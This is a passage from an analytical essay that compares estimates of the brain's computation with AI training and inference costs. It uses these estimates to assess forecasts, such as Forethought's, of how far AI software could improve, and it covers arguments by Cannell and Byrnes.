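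Missing computation could still be part of the problem. In the worm model with a body, more detailed synapses seemed to make the movements more realistic. More detailed ion channels in selected neurons did not, and the error was 14.8 per cent with them and 13.1 per cent without. The wiring map also omits the processing done by signals that travel outside synapses, but these signals are slow and would probably take little computation to add. Measuring all the parameters and checking whether a simple model still failed would settle the question, but nobody has been able to do this.

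### Do the successes apply to the rest of the brain?

Researchers chose most of these circuits because they knew the inputs and the correct outputs. They can compare a retina model with spikes in the optic nerve, or check whether sugar activates a feeding neuron. Nobody can specify the correct output of the prefrontal cortex this way, so even a correct simple model of it couldn't get a comparable score. Researchers are also less likely to publish models that fail. Carlsmith gives less weight to estimates based on the retina and visual cortex, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex does.

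A model can also predict a circuit's activity without being able to do the circuit's job. The variance that the mouse model fails to explain could be detail that the rest of the brain ignores, or essential for recognising an object. Researchers can find out which with a replacement test, like the one in blind mice, but they have done very few.

A model can help us estimate how much computation a function needs even if it doesn't work the way the animal does. We can't learn how flies walk from the digital sphinx, but its networks are enough to make a simulated fly walk. The fly vision models that prefer the wrong direction likewise show how little computation is enough to estimate motion.

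The table gives estimates of the computation some of these models need. The estimate for Lappalainen's model assumes two FLOPs per connection and 200 updates a second. The estimate for Shiu's model assumes ten FLOPs per neuron per millisecond and ignores the spikes because few neurons fire. The human retina has roughly 10⁸ neurons, including its light-sensitive cells.

| Model | FLOP/s | FLOP/s per neuron |
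|---|---:|---:|
| Fly motion pathways (Lappalainen and colleagues) | 6 × 10⁸ | 13,000 |
| Fly brain (Shiu and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 10,000 |
| Human retina, Moravec's estimate | 10⁹ | 10 |
| Human retina, scaled up from learned networks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Human brain, Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 10,000 |

The two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Multiplying each by Moravec's ratio of 100,000 gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain from his estimate and 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s from the learned networks. Moravec probably left out some of the retina's work, but the networks probably do more arithmetic than that work requires. They reprocess a window of past input at every step, as did the deep network that imitated a single pyramidal cell. Replacing the window with running memories saved a lot of computation for that cell and might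 do the same for the retina.

The fly models need about as much computation per neuron as Carlsmith's central estimate for humans. This is weak support for his figure, because a fly neuron has a few hundred synapses rather than the thousands on a human neuron. Fly neurons are also so small that signals barely change as they cross the cell, so Lappalainen and colleagues could treat most of the neurons in their model as single points. Signals change more across a human pyramidal cell, which has more than a centimetre of dendrites.

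## How do these factors change estimates of the room left for AI?

Some forecasters use estimates of how much computation the brain does to judge how far AI software could still improve. If people learn with far less computation than AI does, better software should be able to close at least part of the gap. Removing overhead from the brain estimate makes the gap look larger, and adding dendritic computation makes it look smaller. The effect on the total room for improvement is harder to work out, because forecasters may have counted the same overhead elsewhere.

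### From AI to the brain, and from the brain to the limits

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden considered what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers. Better software would make the AI a better researcher, which would lead to better software, until the software approached the best possible. They estimated the distance to that limit in two steps, with human learning as the point between them.

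A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, uses

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOPs

Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOPs to train and that, once trained, it does as much research per FLOP as a human expert. AI would then learn four orders of magnitude less efficiently than people. Since both figures are uncertain, they widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

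The assumed training run is larger than any whose size is public. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, or 500 human lifetimes. Companies rarely publish such figures, and the largest models of 2026 have probably used more. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At the usual six FLOPs per active parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or three lifetimes.

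The second step runs from human learning to the limits of software. The table lists Forethought's guesses at how much each improvement could add.

| Improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---:|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10–100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant learning | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
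| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3–10 |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10¹⁴, or 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top figure was extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they lowered it to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the first step gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Hardware and software together have recently raised the effective computation behind AI about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as one year of progress at recent rates.

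Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) gave a higher estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, an earlier paper from the same organisation. They assumed a training run of 10²⁹ FLOPs, which makes the first gap five orders of magnitude instead of four. They then added another 4 to 12 orders and settled on about 13 in total.

Most of the second step is guesswork. In the comments on the forum version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a critic asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 3 million. Davidson replied that he had asked various people to guess, and that the estimate for learning algorithms stood for "all other possible improvements" and was especially ungrounded. He still thought the exercise was informative, because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements on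 the brain but turned up several.

### What if the brain estimate is wrong?

If nine tenths of the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is overhead, a lifetime of learning takes 10²³ useful FLOPs, and the gap between a person and an AI trained with 10²⁸ FLOPs grows from four orders of magnitude to five. If dendrites multiply the brain's computation by 1,000, a lifetime takes 10²⁷ FLOPs and the gap shrinks to one order of magnitude. If the brain performs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, an estimate based on imitating neurons with deep networks, a lifetime would take 2 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, and the AI would already learn more efficiently than a person.

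These changes needn't affect the total. The room left for AI is

(brain's efficiency ÷ AI's efficiency) × (best possible efficiency ÷ brain's efficiency)

and the brain's efficiency cancels out. The brain is only a stepping stone, so moving it closer to one bank moves it further from the other. A new brain estimate changes the total only if the second factor stays the same, and whether it should depends on what the guesses in the table already include. The next table works through the cases in orders of magnitude, starting from the middle of each of Forethought's ranges.

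| Assumption about the brain | AI to brain | Brain to limits | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as in the original | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Nine tenths is overhead that the list left out | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Nine tenths is overhead that the list included | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Dendrites add a factor of 1,000, all of it needed | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Dendrites add a factor of 1,000, none of it needed | 1 | 10 | 11 |

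Only the fourth row leaves much less room, and it may be too pessimistic. If human-level thought needed 1,000 times as much computation, AI would probably need more than 10²⁸ FLOPs to reach it, and the first gap would widen again.

An extra order of magnitude or two would make little difference to the more moderate forecasts. Forethought's simulations gave a chance of about 60 per cent that AI would make more than three years' progress in one year, and about 20 per cent that it would make more than ten. After a reader pointed out that the high figures multiplied to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 the paper then gave, Davidson reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 instead of 10 for the second step. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose by about 10 percentage points, because in the model a higher limit lets progress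 accelerate for longer.

### Is the overhead already on the list?

Forethought's list has no separate entry for noise or redundant neurons. The closest is the entry on physical constraints, which covers the slow speed of signals across the brain, synapses' ability to learn only from what happens nearby, and the brain's inability to share weights. Unreliable synapses would fit there too, but the paper doesn't mention them.

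The brain's lack of weight sharing causes some of its repetition. A convolutional network learns one edge detector and applies it everywhere in an image, whereas the visual cortex presumably has to learn one for each part of the visual field. Sharing saves memory and training examples, but not arithmetic when the network runs, because the program still multiplies by the same weights at every position.

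If the entry for better learning algorithms covers all other improvements, anything missing from the other entries could go there. But its range stops at 30, which is too low for someone who believes that 99 per cent of the brain's activity is overhead, since that implies a factor of 100.

The largest entry, for too little data, contains more of the overhead than its name suggests. It relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

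error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Forethought treats the brain as a network with 10¹⁴ weights that takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years, so D is about 10⁹. The formula then gives 1.69 + 0.01 + 1.24. Nearly all the avoidable error comes from a shortage of data, so having this many weights hardly helps. A network with 250 million weights and 8 billion pieces of data would have the same error. Training computation grows with N × D, so the smaller network would need about 50,000 times less.

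Taken literally, this means that a brain with eight times as much experience could manage with one in 400,000 of its synapses. That is hard to believe, and a formula for networks that learn from text may not apply to brains. But anyone who accepts the entry has already allowed for a huge surplus of synapses. Removing repeated neurons and then applying the full factor of 50,000 would subtract many of the same synapses twice.

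### Why the savings don't multiply

The same problem arises among the kinds of overhead themselves. Suppose that several neurons fire to report the same event, and that each reaches the next cell through a single release site with a release probability of 0.2. The chance that at least one message gets through is

1 − 0.8^n

so the brain needs 21 neurons to be 99 per cent sure of delivering it. It would be tempting to claim one saving of a factor of 5, because four in five transmissions fail, and another of 21, because the neurons all carry the same message. Together these would make a factor of 105. But there were only 21 spikes to begin with, so no design can save more than a factor of 21. The extra neurons are there because the synapses fail, and a reliable synapse removes both problems at once.

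Savings also fail to multiply when one kind of overhead is concentrated in a part that the designer also removes. Suppose half of the brain's activity serves sensing and movement and is 99 per cent redundant, while the other half is 50 per cent redundant. Removing the redundancy everywhere leaves 25.5 per cent of the activity. Dropping the sensory and motor half as well would halve this if the savings were independent, but it leaves 25 per cent.

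Silent neurons and the upkeep of cells offer no further saving, because a count of arriving spikes already leaves them out.

### Is the brain already efficient?

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues in detail that AI has little room to improve on the brain. If that is right, AI will use up most of the possible improvements just to reach human level. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell contrasts this view with that of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has described the brain's software as a "kludgy mess of spaghetti-code".

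Cannell bases his argument about hardware on the energy needed to handle information reliably. He treats a synapse as an analog device that multiplies two numbers by counting charged particles. With n particles the relative error is about 1/√n, so a precision of b bits takes about 2^(2b) particles, or about 65,000 for 8 bits. He calculates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt for these multiplications, and that its wiring needs a similar amount. He puts the brain's energy budget at about 10 watts, and so concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

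The result depends heavily on the assumption of 8-bit precision. At 4 bits, which is closer to what researchers have inferred from the sizes of synapses, each operation would need only 256 particles, and the minimum energy for the synapses would fall by a factor of 256. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but expects the most precise ones to dominate the average.

His evidence about the brain's algorithms is less direct. People can recognise what they see in between a tenth of a second and a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each. The brain therefore can't be taking many unnecessary steps in sequence. Artificial networks trained on images also develop early layers much like those of the visual cortex, which suggests that evolution and engineers found similar solutions.

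For learning, he compares a professional Go player, who might play 40,000 games in ten years, with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which he says needed about the same number. He bases this on 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each and gives the total as 4 million positions, but it is 400 million. At 100 positions a game, that is 4 million games. The correction undermines his comparison but helps his main claim, because it makes the brain look better at learning from few examples.

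Cannell limits the claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing. He agrees that brains are very inefficient at multiplying large numbers. He also excludes methods of thinking that people learn, such as how to develop a theory in physics. AI research depends heavily on such methods.

Some critics replied that the argument judges the brain by the energy needed to do exactly what its synapses do. A brain will naturally score well by that standard, but a different system might not need to do all of the same work. Others objected that Cannell counts every noisy synaptic event as a useful multiplication, even though engineers can delete much of an artificial network without changing its behaviour. He answered that people rate a graphics chip by the operations it performs, even when a badly written program wastes most of them, and that how well the software uses the hardware is a separate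 matter.

That answer is a reasonable defence of his claim about energy, but it doesn't show that the brain needs all the operations it performs, which is what matters for AI software. A brain could use the least possible energy on each operation and still perform a hundred times more operations than its tasks require.

### How small could a human-level AI be?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a conservative upper bound on the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. He estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second and allowed one FLOP for each, reasoning that a plausible account of what dendrites do involves only simple logic. He also expected engineers who understood the brain's algorithms to reduce this requirement further, perhaps by a factor of 100, by writing those algorithms directly for a computer instead of imitating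 neurons. He did not derive that factor.

The computer scientist David Dalrymple estimated about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹⁴ synapses. He guessed that each small compartment of a neuron has around ten variables that interact in complicated ways and change about 100 times a second. Most of this computation would serve learning and memory, and he said his estimate would be much lower without them. The two disagree by a factor of about 1,000, largely because they differ on how much computation learning takes.

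Byrnes also argued that the brain stores much less than its number of synapses suggests. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. At that rate, the whole cortex would hold 10¹¹ bits, which is roughly 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He later wrote that 100 gigabytes would not change his conclusions much.

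Memory may limit an AI more than arithmetic does. The gaming graphics card that Byrnes had in mind performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and reads 10¹² bytes a second. It could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, but if a brain needed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the card would take 100 seconds to read all those bytes once.

Commenters objected that Byrnes had assumed what he needed to prove, since a language model from 2022 might lack much of what a person knows about language. They also argued that spare capacity is useful even if it ends up storing little information. A larger network generally learns more from each example, and a person gets far fewer examples than a language model. A compressed version of what an adult brain has learned could then use that knowledge but might be poor at adding to it. Byrnes replied that learning of this kind probably accounts for less than 1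 per cent of the spikes that reach synapses, though nobody has measured the share, and that a program could therefore handle it separately and keep the rest small.

Cannell added that graphics cards are badly suited to the brain's scattered connections. He estimated that representing the missing connections as zeros would turn 10¹⁴ synapses into at least 10¹⁵, and that updating them 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's bound. Because the chip rather than the task creates this extra work, it affects what someone would have to buy today more than how good software could become.

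### AI has overhead too

A fair comparison removes overhead from both the brain and the AI system. Programmers can often prune most of a trained network's weights, and chips spend much of their time multiplying by numbers close to zero. If nine tenths of the AI's 10²⁸ FLOPs is also overhead, the useful amounts are 10²⁷ for the AI and 10²³ for the brain, and the gap is back to four orders of magnitude.

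The right comparison depends on its purpose. To test whether brains have a better learning algorithm, we should exclude waste from both the brain and the AI. But an estimate of how far software can improve should include the AI's overhead, because eliminating it is one of the improvements. Some of that overhead may be hard to eliminate, as may the brain's, because large networks are often easier to train than the small ones that programmers later extract from them.

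### What does current AI show about the brain?

If a system performs a task, its computation is enough for that task. Kimi K2 uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, so writing 50 tokens a second takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.3 per cent of Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The model can write working programs and answer questions on more subjects than any one person knows. If it writes 10,000 tokens while working on a problem, it uses about as many FLOPs as the brain would use in 0.6 seconds under that estimate. For work that such models do as well as people, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is clearly far more than necessary.

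This doesn't show that the brain wastes 99.7 per cent of its computation, because a person writing a program also sees, sits upright and remembers the afternoon. Byrnes tried to allow for this by comparing GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with only the tenth of the cortex that deals with similar knowledge. Assuming that one thought takes 0.3 seconds and the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, he found that this tenth uses ten times as much computation as the model. If the cortex performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, also within his range, the two use the same amount. The comparison can't be used to check the estimate of the brain's computation, because its result depends on that estimate.

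Current models may fail because they lack the right training or algorithm, so their failures do not show that they need more computation to run. Later models of the same size often succeed where earlier ones failed.

Running a trained model also takes little computation partly because so much went into training it. Kimi K2 learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, while Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words by age 64, roughly a thousand times fewer. The brain's extra synapses and activity may let it learn from so little. If so, a model that learned from a thousand times more text is weak evidence about whether they are overhead. An AI that mastered a new profession from a few years of ordinary experience, with less than 10²⁴ FLOPs for all its training, would be much better evidence that the extra synapses and activity are overhead.
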